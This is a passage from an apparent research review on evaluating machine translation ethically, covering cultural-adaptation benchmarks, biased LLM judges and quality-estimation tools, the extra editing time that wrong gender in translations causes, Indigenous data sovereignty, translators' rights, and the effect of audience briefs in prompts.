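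Failure rates were about 9% in CULTURE-MT, published in May, and about 20% in CULTURE-CMT, published in November. The two benchmarks use different judges and different kinds of text, so the increase does not mean that LLMs got worse. Wu and colleagues started with 40,000 comments and kept the difficult ones, so their rates do not show how often translation fails on a real platform. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 are the newest well-known models in any of these tests, and their developers have all released stronger ones since.

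Human ratings show how far an LLM judge can distort such figures. In *Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, had people and two LLM judges score the same translations of 980 titles, posts and comments. One judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other was the team's own, which can look up unfamiliar expressions online. The table gives the share of translations that the human raters and each LLM judge found culturally ineffective.

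| Model | Human raters | Judge with online search | Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-X-7B-SFT | 22.3% | 32.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 20.1% | 38.2% |
| CUE-MT-27B | 7.3% | 11.7% | 4.4% |

CUE-MT-27B is a version of Qwen3.5-27B with further training for social media. This training reduced the failure rate by about 15 percentage points in the human ratings and by 34 points in the Gemini judge's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the translations that CUE-MT learned from, so it may have favored its own style. The judge with online search rated Seed-X well below Qwen3.5-27B, although people considered them equal.

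A judge can also lack the cultural knowledge it is supposed to test. In gaming, the Chinese term *yìngkòng* means immobilising an opponent, but on social media it can mean that something is captivating. A judge that recognises only the gaming sense may approve of "forcibly controlled" as a translation even when the social media sense is meant. With online search, the judge's accuracy on the four-level scale rose only from 44.5% to 52.6%.

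Training for cultural effectiveness can also harm the translation of formal text. In a test on general texts, "assisted Carter in diplomatically handling world affairs" became "helped Carter handle a lot of international stuff", which is too informal and leaves out "diplomatically".

### Do LLMs translate literally or adapt?

Two of these studies seem to conflict on how LLMs translate without instructions about which approach to take. Yuan and colleagues find that the models tend towards semantic translation, which stays close to the source, while Wang and Di find that the models tend towards domestication, which adapts the text to the reader's culture.

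To identify each model's default approach, Yuan and colleagues had it translate the same passages three times. One prompt gave no guidance, one asked for semantic translation, and one asked for communicative translation. They then measured how similar the translations' embeddings were. For most models, the version without guidance was closer to the semantic version than to the communicative one.

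Wang and Di sorted the translations by strategy. Domestication included replacing a cultural image with a local one or a general term, and foreignization included literal translation and copying the sound of a word. Each model used only one of these strategies in over 80% of cases, and domestication was clearly more common.

One of Wang and Di's examples shows how both findings could be true. A character in the novel is a *xiāng bōbo*, literally a steaming hot bun, meaning that everybody wants him. Itō kept the bun and explained it in brackets. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced it with *hipparidako*, a Japanese idiom for someone in great demand. Wang and Di count this as domestication because the bun is gone. But in their semantic prompt, Yuan and colleagues ask a model to preserve the meaning and avoid paraphrase or added information, and they don't mention images. A model could follow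 that prompt and still write *hipparidako*. Its translation would then match the one it produced without guidance, and Yuan and colleagues would count the match as a preference for semantic translation.

The embeddings also represent whole sentences, in which the cultural phrase may be only a few words. A model could replace the bun, translate everything else closely, and still be scored as mostly semantic.

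The two studies also used different texts and languages. Wang and Di selected passages for their cultural content and translated them between two cultures with much in common. For *yīnsī*, the Chinese court of the dead, Itō could use the court of Enma, the equivalent judge in Japanese tradition. English has nothing as close, so an LLM translating into English has fewer opportunities to substitute a local equivalent. Wang and Di also found that reasoning models domesticated more, and most of the models in Yuan and colleagues' comparison did not reason first.

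The conflict therefore probably comes more from differing definitions than from differences in how the models behave. LLMs seem to stay close to the plain meaning of a sentence, but replace an unfamiliar image with an idiom when the target language has a suitable one. Researchers could check this by sorting CanMT's 137 Chinese-to-Japanese passages into Wang and Di's categories.

Asking for a different approach had little effect on cultural adaptation. With the communicative prompt, GPT-4o's score for naturalness rose from 4.61 to 4.94 and its score for fidelity fell from 5.10 to 4.94, but its score for cultural adaptation rose by only 0.02. The cultural adaptation score rose for seven of the 12 model versions and fell for five, never by more than 0.10. A user who wants the translation to keep the bun would do better to ask for that specifically.

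### Why raters disagree

Van Doren and colleagues measured agreement between their raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance. Large differences count for more than small ones. The phrase ratings had an alpha of 0.45, so the raters disagreed 55% as much as they would by chance. Van Doren and colleagues call this level of agreement moderate, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below about 0.67.

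Yuan and colleagues reported Kendall's tau values from 0.42 to 0.49 across their five scales. These values are not directly comparable to an alpha of 0.45, because tau depends only on the order in which raters rank the translations. If one rater scored every translation exactly two points lower than another, tau would not change, but alpha would fall sharply.

Low agreement could be noise, such as carelessness or confusion about the scale, or raters may really see the same translation differently. Differences in how strict raters are in general explain little of the disagreement. Van Doren and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the standard deviation was 1.76 between phrases and 0.70 between raters, giving variances of about 3.1 and 0.5. This kind of model fixes the remaining variance at π²/3, or about 3.3. Raters' strictness therefore accounts for only about 7% of the total variance,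 and the difficulty of the phrases for about 45%. The other 48% combines carelessness, real disagreement about particular phrases, and differences in quality between individual translations.

Alpha can also be low when most ratings are similar. It was 0.31 for puns, 0.38 for holidays, 0.40 for idioms and 0.44 for cultural concepts. All four figures are below the overall 0.45, probably because the combined data include easy contrasts, such as a good translation of "Valentine's Day" and a very bad translation of a pun. Holidays mostly got high marks, so small differences of opinion had a large effect on alpha. The same may be true of Mandarin, which had one of the lowest alphas, at about 0.27, but also some of the highest ratings. That alpha alone does not show that Taiwanese raters were divided over their culture.

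Some disagreement is about degree. Two experts who scored translations for CULTURE-MT chose the same one of four levels 72% of the time, but agreed on whether a translation was effective 93% of the time. However, they followed detailed rules, which can produce agreement partly by prescribing what raters should value.

The best evidence of real disagreement comes from Wang and Di, who compared groups of raters. Japanese students gave Itō's translation an average of 3.70 for readability, while Japanese professors gave it 4.52. Interviews afterwards showed that the students had judged mainly how easy the text was to follow, while the professors wanted language that suited an old novel, even if it was harder to read. Chinese raters tended to care more about faithfulness to Chinese culture, and Japanese raters more about appropriateness in Japanese. Carelessness would not consistently raise or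 lower one group's scores. Each group had only four members, so one unusual rater could have shifted the average, but the interviews make a real difference in taste more likely.

Researchers could separate the two causes better by having the same people score the same translations again some weeks later. If raters repeat their own scores but still differ from each other, they really disagree. If they contradict their own earlier scores, they are adding noise. Averaging is a sensible way to handle noise, but it hides real disagreement. The published readability score for Itō's translation, 4.11, is halfway between the students' view and the professors', so it is a poor guide for a publisher who wants to sell the novel to either group.

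## Whether the scores detect the harm people experience

A high score on a standard measure is evidence of ethical competence only if the score would fall when a system treats people badly. Han and colleagues showed that common measures often miss the loss of cultural meaning when Chinese expressions are translated. A measure may also be biased, so that a system can raise its score by becoming less fair. Or it may be unrelated to what people lose through a bad translation, such as time, money or the chance to make themselves understood.

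### Equal translations, unequal scores

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 quality estimation tools, which work without a reference translation: seven neural networks built for the purpose and four LLMs that the researchers prompted for a score. They used human translations that differ only in gender. If an English sentence doesn't reveal whether an academic is a man or a woman, for example, a tool scores one Italian version with the masculine form and one with the feminine. The researchers then calculate:

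ratio = score of the feminine version / score of the masculine version

A fair tool would have a ratio of 1, but most had a ratio significantly below 1 in all eight target languages. Most also gave gender-neutral wording lower scores than gendered wording. A likely reason is that masculine forms are more common in their training text. A feminine form is therefore slightly unusual, and unusual wording is often a sign of a poor translation.

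When the sentence did reveal the gender, the tools mostly gave the right version the higher score, but they failed more often for women. CometKiwi 22, a widely used tool, failed on 11% of the sentences, and its error rate was 1.7 times as high for women as for men. Sometimes the clue was in the previous sentence, which these tools are not designed to use. The researchers supplied that sentence, first in English only and then with a translation. Adding the translation reduced CometKiwi 22's error rate from 28% to 19%, but mostly for men. The error rate for women went from slightly lower than the rate for men to nearly seven times as high.

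A tool can also have a ratio close to 1 because it doesn't detect gender. The small LLM Mistral 7B had an almost perfect average ratio of 0.996 on sentences without a gender clue. On sentences with a clue in the context, it gave the right and wrong versions the same score 85% of the time.

*GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) built a larger test from the English texts about occupations that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had used on translation systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated each text into 11 languages, then wrote a second version of each translation that differed only in the gender of the occupation. It also translated the English texts into Turkish and Finnish as additional source texts. This gave 8,771 pairs for each of 33 language combinations.

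All ten tools in the analysis scored the masculine and feminine versions differently. Every tool favoured the masculine version for the ten occupations with the strongest masculine preference, which included ships' engineers and plumbers. The strongest feminine preferences, for occupations such as fashion models, child care workers and midwives, were weaker than the masculine ones, and the tools often disagreed about them. The tools therefore seem to combine a general preference for the masculine with stereotypes about particular jobs.

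The published sizes of these preferences are less reliable. Filandrianos and colleagues divide the average difference between the two versions by the gap between the tool's lowest and highest scores. The average difference cannot be larger than that gap, yet the figure for one tool, UvA-MT, is 104%. UvA-MT also scored only translations from English. That may be why the bias appears larger for English sources than for Finnish or Turkish ones, a result the researchers found hard to explain.

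### How a small preference spreads

The two scores often differ by only 1% or 2%, but developers use them to make yes-or-no decisions. To build a training set, they may collect millions of translated sentences from the web and keep those that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, they would keep a masculine translation that scores 0.81 and discard an equally good feminine one that scores 0.79.

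Zaranis and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 0.8 on the tool CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine Italian translations in their test and 63% of the feminine ones. If 30% of the gendered references in a training set were feminine, filtering at those rates would reduce that share to 26.5%. A system that learned from the filtered text and always picked the likelier form could reduce the share further. The researchers did not train such a system, so the size of this further reduction is unknown.

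Developers also use these tools to choose between translations. In another experiment, the translation model TowerInstruct produced 50 candidates for each sentence without a gender clue, and a tool picked the best. Masculine wording led feminine wording by 45.7 on the researchers' scale without any tool, 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 and 43.5 with CometKiwi 23 XXL. Zaranis and colleagues conclude that a biased tool worsens the disparity and a fairer one reduces it.

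That reading is doubtful because the changes are small and CometKiwi 23 XXL is the same tool that would have filtered out so many feminine translations. On sentences with no clue to gender, it favoured the masculine more strongly than CometKiwi 22 did. A tool's bias on matched pairs may therefore poorly predict its effect on real candidate translations, which differ in much more than gender. Most of the masculine lead came from TowerInstruct.

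### Correcting the scores

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, try to remove the bias without replacing the tool. Their method has four steps:

1. An LLM looks for words in the source that affect gender, and decides whether each one settles the gender or leaves it open.
2. An LLM writes versions of the translation in the other genders, including a neutral one.
3. The ordinary tool scores every version. An LLM that can compare the versions also scores the original translation.
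4. A formula combines the two scores of the original translation.

final score = w × LLM's score + (1 − w) × tool's score, where w = B / (1 + B)

*B* is five times the tool's bias on that sentence. If the source leaves the gender open, the bias is the difference between the tool's highest and lowest scores for the versions. If the source makes the gender clear, the bias is the amount by which a wrong version outscores the right one. A bias of 0.02 makes *B* 0.1, so the LLM's score counts for about 9% of the total. A bias of 0.2 raises that share to half.

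The table gives the ratio of feminine to masculine scores for CometKiwi 22 when the gender is open.

| Translation from English into | Tool alone | With FairQE | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.9937 | 0.9993 | 89% |
| Spanish | 0.9832 | 0.9947 | 68% |
| Hindi | 0.9909 | 0.9965 | 62% |
| Italian | 0.9791 | 0.9917 | 60% |
| Arabic | 0.9851 | 0.9938 | 58% |
| French | 0.9783 | 0.9857 | 34% |

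The correction works, but unevenly. With another tool, MetricX 24 L, it closed only 6% of the gap in French and 7% in Arabic. The LLM's own scores were no fairer than CometKiwi 22's, with average ratios of 0.983 and 0.985 respectively, but combining the two raised the ratio to 0.994. The formula probably helps because it brings in the LLM mainly where the tool's scores diverge.

FairQE did much less for neutral wording. In Spanish, the ratio of neutral to gendered scores rose only from 0.9689 to 0.9693, so a system that avoided guessing the gender would still score lower. When the source made the gender clear, CometKiwi 22 picked the right Hindi version 74% of the time with FairQE, up from 55%, which was barely better than guessing. Agreement with human ratings also improved on English–German translations, from 0.743 to 0.812 on a combined measure, so making the scores fairer did not reduce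 their general accuracy there. Jang and colleagues tested only the scores, so it is still unknown whether developers who filter data with FairQE get fairer translations.

### The time it takes to put a translation right

Even an unbiased score would not measure how much a wrongly gendered translation harms people. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 had involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of those, people merely checked a system's output.

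To measure a harm directly, the researchers had 88 participants correct translations by Google Translate. Most were professional translators, and one group was made up of Italian high-school students with fairly good English. The task imitates the situation of someone who needs a biography or CV translated. Each set contained 250 English sentences that require a gendered translation. Two different participants corrected the output for each sentence, one so that it referred to a woman and the other so that it referred to a man. Participants did not know the purpose of the study and were instructed to correct the gender and otherwise fix only essential errors.

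| Target language and type of sentence | Editors | Time: feminine / masculine | Edits per 100 words: feminine / masculine | Sentences changed: feminine / masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear from the English | Professionals | 2 h 58 min / 2 h 11 min | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, gender of "I" open | Professionals | 2 h 33 min / 1 h 27 min | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, gender of another person open | Professionals | 2 h 38 min / 57 min | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
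| Spanish, gender of another person open | Professionals | 2 h 13 min / 1 h 13 min | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| German, gender of another person open | Professionals | 2 h 12 min / 30 min | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, gender of another person open | Students | 2 h 8 min / 29 min | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. The gap was smallest where the English made the gender clear, but even there the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students worked faster than the professionals because they changed little except gendered words, so their results best isolate the effect of gender.

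The time ratio is somewhat too high because sentences that needed no correction counted as zero seconds, although an editor still has to read them. Most of these sentences were masculine. If reading each one took five seconds, the feminine versions would take 1.8 times as long as the masculine ones on average, rather than 2.2 times, which is still a large difference.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the financial cost for the Italian sets that professionals edited, which averaged 5,629 words. Under a scheme that charges by the amount of editing, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine €177.30, and the client would pay the difference. Under a flat rate per word, both would cost €177.30 and the translator would do the extra work unpaid. The €25 difference depends on where the price bands fall, because the rate rises at ten edits per 100 words and the feminine average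 was 10.9. With slightly fewer edits to the feminine version, both would have cost the same, so editing time is better evidence than cost.

The researchers then checked whether an existing measure of bias would have revealed the gap. The measure is the difference between the output's BLEU scores against a feminine and a masculine reference translation. Across individual sentences, its correlation with the extra editing was −0.19. A negative sign is expected, since a higher BLEU score should mean less editing, but the measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation in extra editing. COMET did even worse. BLEU and COMET are similarity scores, however, and a count of wrong genders might have matched the editors' work better.

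*What the Harm?* covers one translation system and uses sentences chosen for their gendered words. The gap would be smaller in a text that seldom mentions people. The paper also measures harm only to people who correct the output. A woman who can't read Italian and sends out her translated biography uncorrected spends no time on corrections, but she may be worse off than someone who does.

### Users who cannot check

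In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors were no less confident in their choice of picture when the translation was wrong. Visitors misled by an error more often reported comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help people without good Spanish. Misleading errors only slightly reduced willingness to use the tool again, which averaged 2.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 among people who saw harmless changes of meaning. Clumsy English lowered it to 2.81, so it put people off at least as much as misleading errors did.

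Some kinds of help can improve people's decisions about whether to trust a translation. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), people who knew only one of the languages decided whether a translation was good enough to share, first without help and then with it. Highlighting likely errors did not significantly improve their decisions, but an LLM's explanation of the errors did, as did a translation back into the original language. The best results came from a table of questions and answers for comparing the content of the source with that of the translation.

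These aids help users find errors of meaning more than choices that concern fairness. For example, "The doctor is late" becomes *Der Arzt ist spät dran* in German, which translates back as "The doctor is late." The masculine is lost, as the difference between *du* and *Sie* would be, so a user who checked the translation this way would conclude that nothing was wrong. A table of questions would help only if it included one such as "Does the translation indicate whether the doctor is a man or a woman?"

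### Whether the message gets through

Some researchers check whether a translation lets people do what they needed it for, rather than scoring it. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used 360 short English texts that each describe exactly one person, such as an architect who is happy to discuss her career. Four LLMs translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people in each translation.

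EuroLLM 22B had the highest quality estimation scores in all three languages, but readers of its translations counted the people in the text correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. Gemma 3 12B scored up to two points lower on quality estimation, and its readers were right 87% to 89% of the time. Readers usually miscounted because a person's gender changed partway through the text. If the architect is a woman in one sentence and "he" in the next, a reader may reasonably think there are two people.

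Mohammed and colleagues connect this with news reports of asylum applications that were rejected after "I" became "we" in translation, which made one applicant look like several. The texts in their experiment are much simpler than an asylum claim, and four models are too few to establish how closely quality and accuracy are related. But the experiment shows that a gender error can make a reader misunderstand the facts as well as misdescribe someone.

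In a longer task, AI agents played Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven powers negotiate and then move their armies. Three powers wrote in German, French or Arabic and four in English, and one of five LLMs translated between them. Over 75 games, quality scores were only weakly related to how well the players coordinated. The scores fell sharply when a translation began with a phrase like "Sure, here is the translation", which did no detectable harm to the game, but barely changed when a translation turned "disarmament" into "armament". This mistake occurred 46 times, and games with more of them tended to have more failed orders and more conflicts, although the correlations were modest (0.32 and 0.34). AI players may also handle a strange message differently from people.

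In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) had 174 English speakers read out requests, such as a description of symptoms for a pharmacist. One of four speech translation systems translated each recording into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered questions about the message, and a bilingual checker marked the answers and rated the translation. The English speakers rated how usable the translation was from 1 to 5, before and after they saw these results. Only about half of the 1,738 exchanges counted as usable.

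| Speakers | Rating before seeing the results | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Native speakers of Hindi | 3.76 | 3.35 |

The gap in ratings between White Americans and Hindi speakers grew from 0.30 to 0.52 once people knew how the exchange had gone, which suggests the systems served Hindi speakers worse. The gap between White and Black Americans hardly changed (0.38 and 0.39). It could come from a general difference in trust, so the ratings alone do not show that Black speakers got worse translations.

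Attanasio and colleagues also report that the share of correctly answered questions predicted usability much better than standard quality scores did. This is partly a result of the study's design, because the speakers had just seen the answers when they gave their final rating. The share of correct answers is still a sensible measure, since a translation that leaves a pharmacist mistaken about how long a patient has been ill is a bad one for the pharmacist, whatever its quality score.

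### What four communities say matters

Researchers decide which tasks to test, and the people affected might choose others. Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, analysed 79,286 social media posts and comments about machine translation from 2019 to 2025. An LLM sorted these into four groups: AI developers, language learners, companies that sell language services, and professional translators.

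All four groups write about quality, efficiency and reliability, but they mean different things by these terms. For developers, quality mostly means how well a model performs, while the others care more about context, terminology and register. Developers measure efficiency in computing costs and speed, whereas translators want to know whether correcting the output takes less time than translating from scratch. Developers discuss reliability in terms of invented content and system failures, while the other groups ask whether they can trust a tool, who checks its output and who is accountable for it. Language companies are the most positive on every topic, and translators are generally the most critical, including on bias and ethics.

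Some of this contrast comes from the method. The LLM was instructed that translators post about workflows, quality problems, pricing and careers, and developers about building and evaluating systems. A developer who complained about register could therefore be labelled a translator. In a manual check, 82% of labels were correct overall, but only 73% were correct on Facebook, which supplied most of the posts. Wang and colleagues also suggest that LLMs have made translators more negative. Negative posts outnumbered positive ones by 26 percentage points for LLMs and 21 for older systems, but with only 211 and 414 posts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

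The sample also leaves out most of the people at risk. None of the four communities is made up of patients, asylum seekers or women described as men in translated job references. Many of these people will never learn that a translation was at fault, so a lack of complaints from them would not show that they are unharmed.

### When a claim of harm is justified

The evidence required depends on the harm. A researcher can show that a system misrepresents women by finding a systematic pattern in its translations that the source texts do not justify, preferably by changing one detail at a time and having people check the results. This does not require evidence that any woman lost time or money. Claiming that readers then think less of women as engineers would require a study of readers.

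A claim that a translation system serves people unequally needs evidence about those people. The strongest evidence compares what happens when members of different groups, or people who need different grammatical forms, use the same system for the same purpose. Editing time provides this comparison for people who correct translations. For everyone else, researchers need to look at wrong decisions, misunderstood requests and rejected applications. Individual cases such as the asylum reports can prove that serious harm happens, but not how often.

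A gap in automatic scores is only a reason to investigate, because the scoring tool may have produced it. The absence of a gap is even weaker evidence. A tool that cannot distinguish *Kollege* (a male colleague) from *Kollegin* (a female colleague) will show no gap between men and women, and neither will a tool whose own bias cancels out the translation system's. To claim that a system does no harm, developers would have to find out what happens to the people who rely on its translations, such as whether a job applicant gets an interview.

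## What developers can do, from data collection to release

Developers of a translation app decide whose text it learns from, which translations to reward in training, what users can specify and which tests to run before release. Each decision is a chance to prevent harm, but most of the available measures take time or money, and the evidence that they work is uneven.

### Who controls a language's data

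Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand that also builds language software. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days for one of the station's projects, according to *Power to the People?* (2022). A US translation company also asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings to build a real-time translation service, according to an article by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Te Hiku's team regarded this as theft of Indigenous data.

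The case for Māori control runs roughly as follows:

1. The language belongs to its speakers collectively. As Moorkens and Jannet explain, Māori communities treat language data as a *taonga*, a treasure that they own together.
2. Whoever builds the tools for a language influences how people will write and speak it.
3. A company with no connection to the language may not notice when its tools get it wrong, and can sell the results back to the people who supplied the data.
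4. So Māori should decide who uses the data and for what, and should be the first to benefit.

Te Hiku puts this into practice with a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, contributors keep ownership of their data, and the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance.

The spelling of Lakota, a language of the North American plains, supports the second premise. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) reports that an outside organisation created a "standard" spelling and sought copyright over cultural materials. Many Lakota object to any single standard, but the Standing Rock community adopted this one because it is easier to teach, and calls it the "suggested" spelling. The project behind the paper digitises old Lakota texts that are in the public domain, but it does not publish them because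 some tribal members do not want outsiders to have them.

Other communities may want something different. For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples in the Americas. Seventeen said their community had no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders, and a strong majority thought a translation system would be useful. Most wanted the data to be public, but they disagreed about who should own it: 29% of the answers named the community, 21% the speakers who took part, and 17% the outside researchers. One respondent was wary of academics because libraries and universities held recordings that the respondent's people could not access.

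Mager and colleagues recruited volunteers online and among people they already knew, and do not present them as representative. The volunteers' answers still show that developers cannot assume either permission or refusal. Some of their worries would remain even if the translations were perfect. For example, some communities use their language to keep meetings and strategies private, and a good translation system would end that privacy. Other respondents mentioned sacred songs or the influence of Western religion. Mager and colleagues therefore advise against training on the Bible without consulting the community, although it is the most widely available text in small languages.

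### The cost of asking first

Consulting communities is slow. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) lists several licences that give communities control, and notes that they take time and trust to set up, which limits how fast data sets can grow. They may also require money that few communities have. Te Hiku had received $15 million in funding by 2022, according to Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022). A patient who needs to understand a consent form this week might reasonably prefer a mediocre system trained on scraped text to waiting ten years for one built in consultation with the community.

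Developers can sometimes build a system without scraping. *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) describes a translation model for Q'eqchi', a Mayan language, that researchers trained on community dictionaries, text used with partners' permission, and artificial sentences. They designed it to run on ordinary computers so that speakers could operate it themselves. Artificial sentences are not enough, however, and the researchers say that the final stage of training needs authentic text from the community.

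Community control may also improve the data. *Vavanagi* (2026), which describes a platform run by speakers of Hula in Papua New Guinea, cites evidence from the Pacific that community-led projects can collect larger and better data sets than visiting linguists. This only partly answers the objection, because some communities have neither the people nor the money to run such a project.

Developers who contact a language community sometimes get no response, as happened when the developers of a system for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language, wrote to its language academy. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), they write that "silence is not treated as consent", and they label their glossary and spelling choices as provisional. They built the system anyway, so the principle limited their claims about it more than their actions. That seems a fair compromise for a reading and writing aid,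 but it would be harder to defend for a system that recorded private conversations.

### Translators who train their replacements

Professional translators also supply training data, usually without meaningful consent. Moorkens gives the hypothetical example of Translator A, who signs a contract that lets a regular employer reuse her translations. The employer trains a system on them. Once the system works well, the employer asks her to correct its output instead of translating, and cuts her rate per word by 30%. The employer also sells the system's services to an arms manufacturer, which she might have refused to work for.

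The Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, protects translations as works in their own right. But translators tend to hand their rights to the client, by contract or by custom, and freelancers have little power to bargain over such terms. Many countries have also created copyright exceptions for training LLMs. Moorkens reports that translators receive no further payment when developers reuse their work.

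Royalties would be difficult to arrange because developers normally remove the translator's name, the date and the project, keeping only the pairs of sentences. This protects privacy, one of the duties Kimera and colleagues list, but it also destroys the record of whom to pay and of any uses the translator objected to. Developers could keep a code number for each translator, but they would have to protect the coded records as personal data under EU law.

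Agreeing on a fee for training rights before the work starts would avoid the need to trace each sentence later. The contract could also exclude certain uses, such as weapons. Such a contract would not help translators whose work developers have already collected from the web.

### Changing what the system learns

If 70% of the doctors in a German training set are men, a developer can add a counterfactual copy of each sentence about a doctor, with the doctor's gender swapped, so that male and female doctors appear equally often. The developer also has to change the articles, adjectives and pronouns that agree with the noun, without changing words that refer to anyone else.

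Balancing the data may not be enough to prevent amplification, since a system that always picks the more probable translation could make every doctor a man even if the probability of *der Arzt* were only 50.1%. The review of gender research that Manna and colleagues cite found that such methods worked only partly.

Te Hiku had more success rebalancing data for a dialect, though in speech recognition rather than translation. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) describe a new version of Te Hiku's software that made fewer errors overall but failed on a feature of the dialect of the far north, where speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*. Earlier versions handled this pronunciation, but the new one sometimes transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

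The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter *h*. The team then added about 90 hours of recordings with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that mixed languages. The fault went away, but because the team made both changes, it is unclear which one fixed it.

Instruction tuning can have mixed effects on how a model handles gender, as Manna and colleagues found with TowerPlus, so developers need to test for bias again after each stage of training. They should also test the quality scores they use in training. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of translation models that Google built from its Gemma 3 models. To create training examples, Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate each text 128 times and MetricX-24, a quality estimation tool, to pick the best translation.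 It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for good output, and MetricX-24 supplied part of that reward.

Jang and colleagues found that a smaller version of this tool gave feminine translations lower scores than equivalent masculine ones. If the version Google used does the same, TranslateGemma could have learned the preference at two points. The published tests measure quality and would not reveal it. Developers could check for it with little effort before training starts by using the tool to score a few hundred pairs of translations that differ only in gender.

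### Telling the system who will read it

Training cannot supply facts about a particular message, such as who it is for. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) tested the effect of including such facts in the prompt. LLMs translated 504 short English texts into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without a brief describing the audience, tone and purpose.

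One text, "I am glad that you agree", was a sarcastic message between two female friends. Without the brief, a model wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, which uses the formal *vous* and leaves the writer's gender open with a bracket. With the brief, it wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, which uses the friendly *tu* and needs no gendered adjective. However, *finalement* ("in the end") adds something the English only implies.

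An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the translations out of 100 for meaning and for "adaptedness", or how well they suited the brief. In the three larger models, with 12 to 31 billion weights, the brief raised adaptedness by an average of 10.2 points and meaning by 2.6. One of these models gained 16.5 points in adaptedness for conversation but only 2.5 for how-to texts, where tone matters less.

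Most of the benefit came from describing the situation rather than dictating tone. This helps users who don't know about *du* and *Sie*, because they can still type "this is for my landlord". If the user gives no brief, a model can write its own from the surrounding paragraph. Briefs written this way achieved 71% of the gain in adaptedness with one model and 80% with another. But the model can't supply a fact that the paragraph lacks, and a wrong guess about the reader could affect the whole translation.

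When given a brief, the smallest model, with 4 billion weights, failed completely on 45.5% of its Javanese translations, for example by producing Indonesian, compared with 7.0% without a brief. Training it on translations by a larger model reduced the failure rate to 4.0%. Developers who want a translator that runs on a cheap phone would need this extra training.

The human evidence behind these figures is thin. One native speaker per language, recruited through the researchers' personal networks, rated 160 translations to check the judge. Their scores for adaptedness correlated with the judge's at 0.82 in French but only 0.54 in Khmer. We cannot tell from five people whether other speakers would agree with them, and people often disagree about tone. Google made both the judge and most of the models tested, although the main findings also held for Qwen3.5, a Chinese model.

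Briefs also seem to help well-served languages most. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred the French translation with a brief in 72% of comparisons and the one without in 16%. For Khmer, the figures were 57% and 40%. A developer who added briefs to an app could therefore improve translations for nearly everyone while widening the gap between languages.

Standard scores would not have shown the improvement, since both xCOMET and chrF++ fell in all five languages when the models received a brief. Giving a 12-billion-parameter model five examples of similar translations instead of a brief raised adaptedness by only 2.9 points, compared with 11.1 for the brief. The examples matched the text's subject but not its politeness, so this result is not evidence against Havaldar and colleagues' method for preserving style, RASTA.

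TranslateGemma's recommended prompt tells the model to respect the target language's "cultural sensitivities", but the official template has no field for the reader or the purpose. It also tells the model to produce only the translation, without explanations, which discourages notes on unresolved translation choices. Google doesn't report testing whether the phrase about sensitivities has any effect. It may not, since Yuan and colleagues found that changing the translation approach in the prompt hardly affected scores for cultural adaptation.

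### What the user sees

An interface can show users alternative translations that would otherwise stay hidden. Bing Translator used to give one translation for every sentence, but Microsoft has since added feminine and masculine variants to reduce gender bias. Google Translate also shows both forms for some languages.

Microsoft also sells translation to other companies through Azure Translator. *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)* (Doss, 2025) describes options for tone and gender, which work only when the customer selects an LLM instead of the standard translation model. LLMs often take longer, so a company that translates live chats may prefer the standard model and lose these options. Even with an LLM, people using the company's app can choose a gender only if the company builds a button for it.

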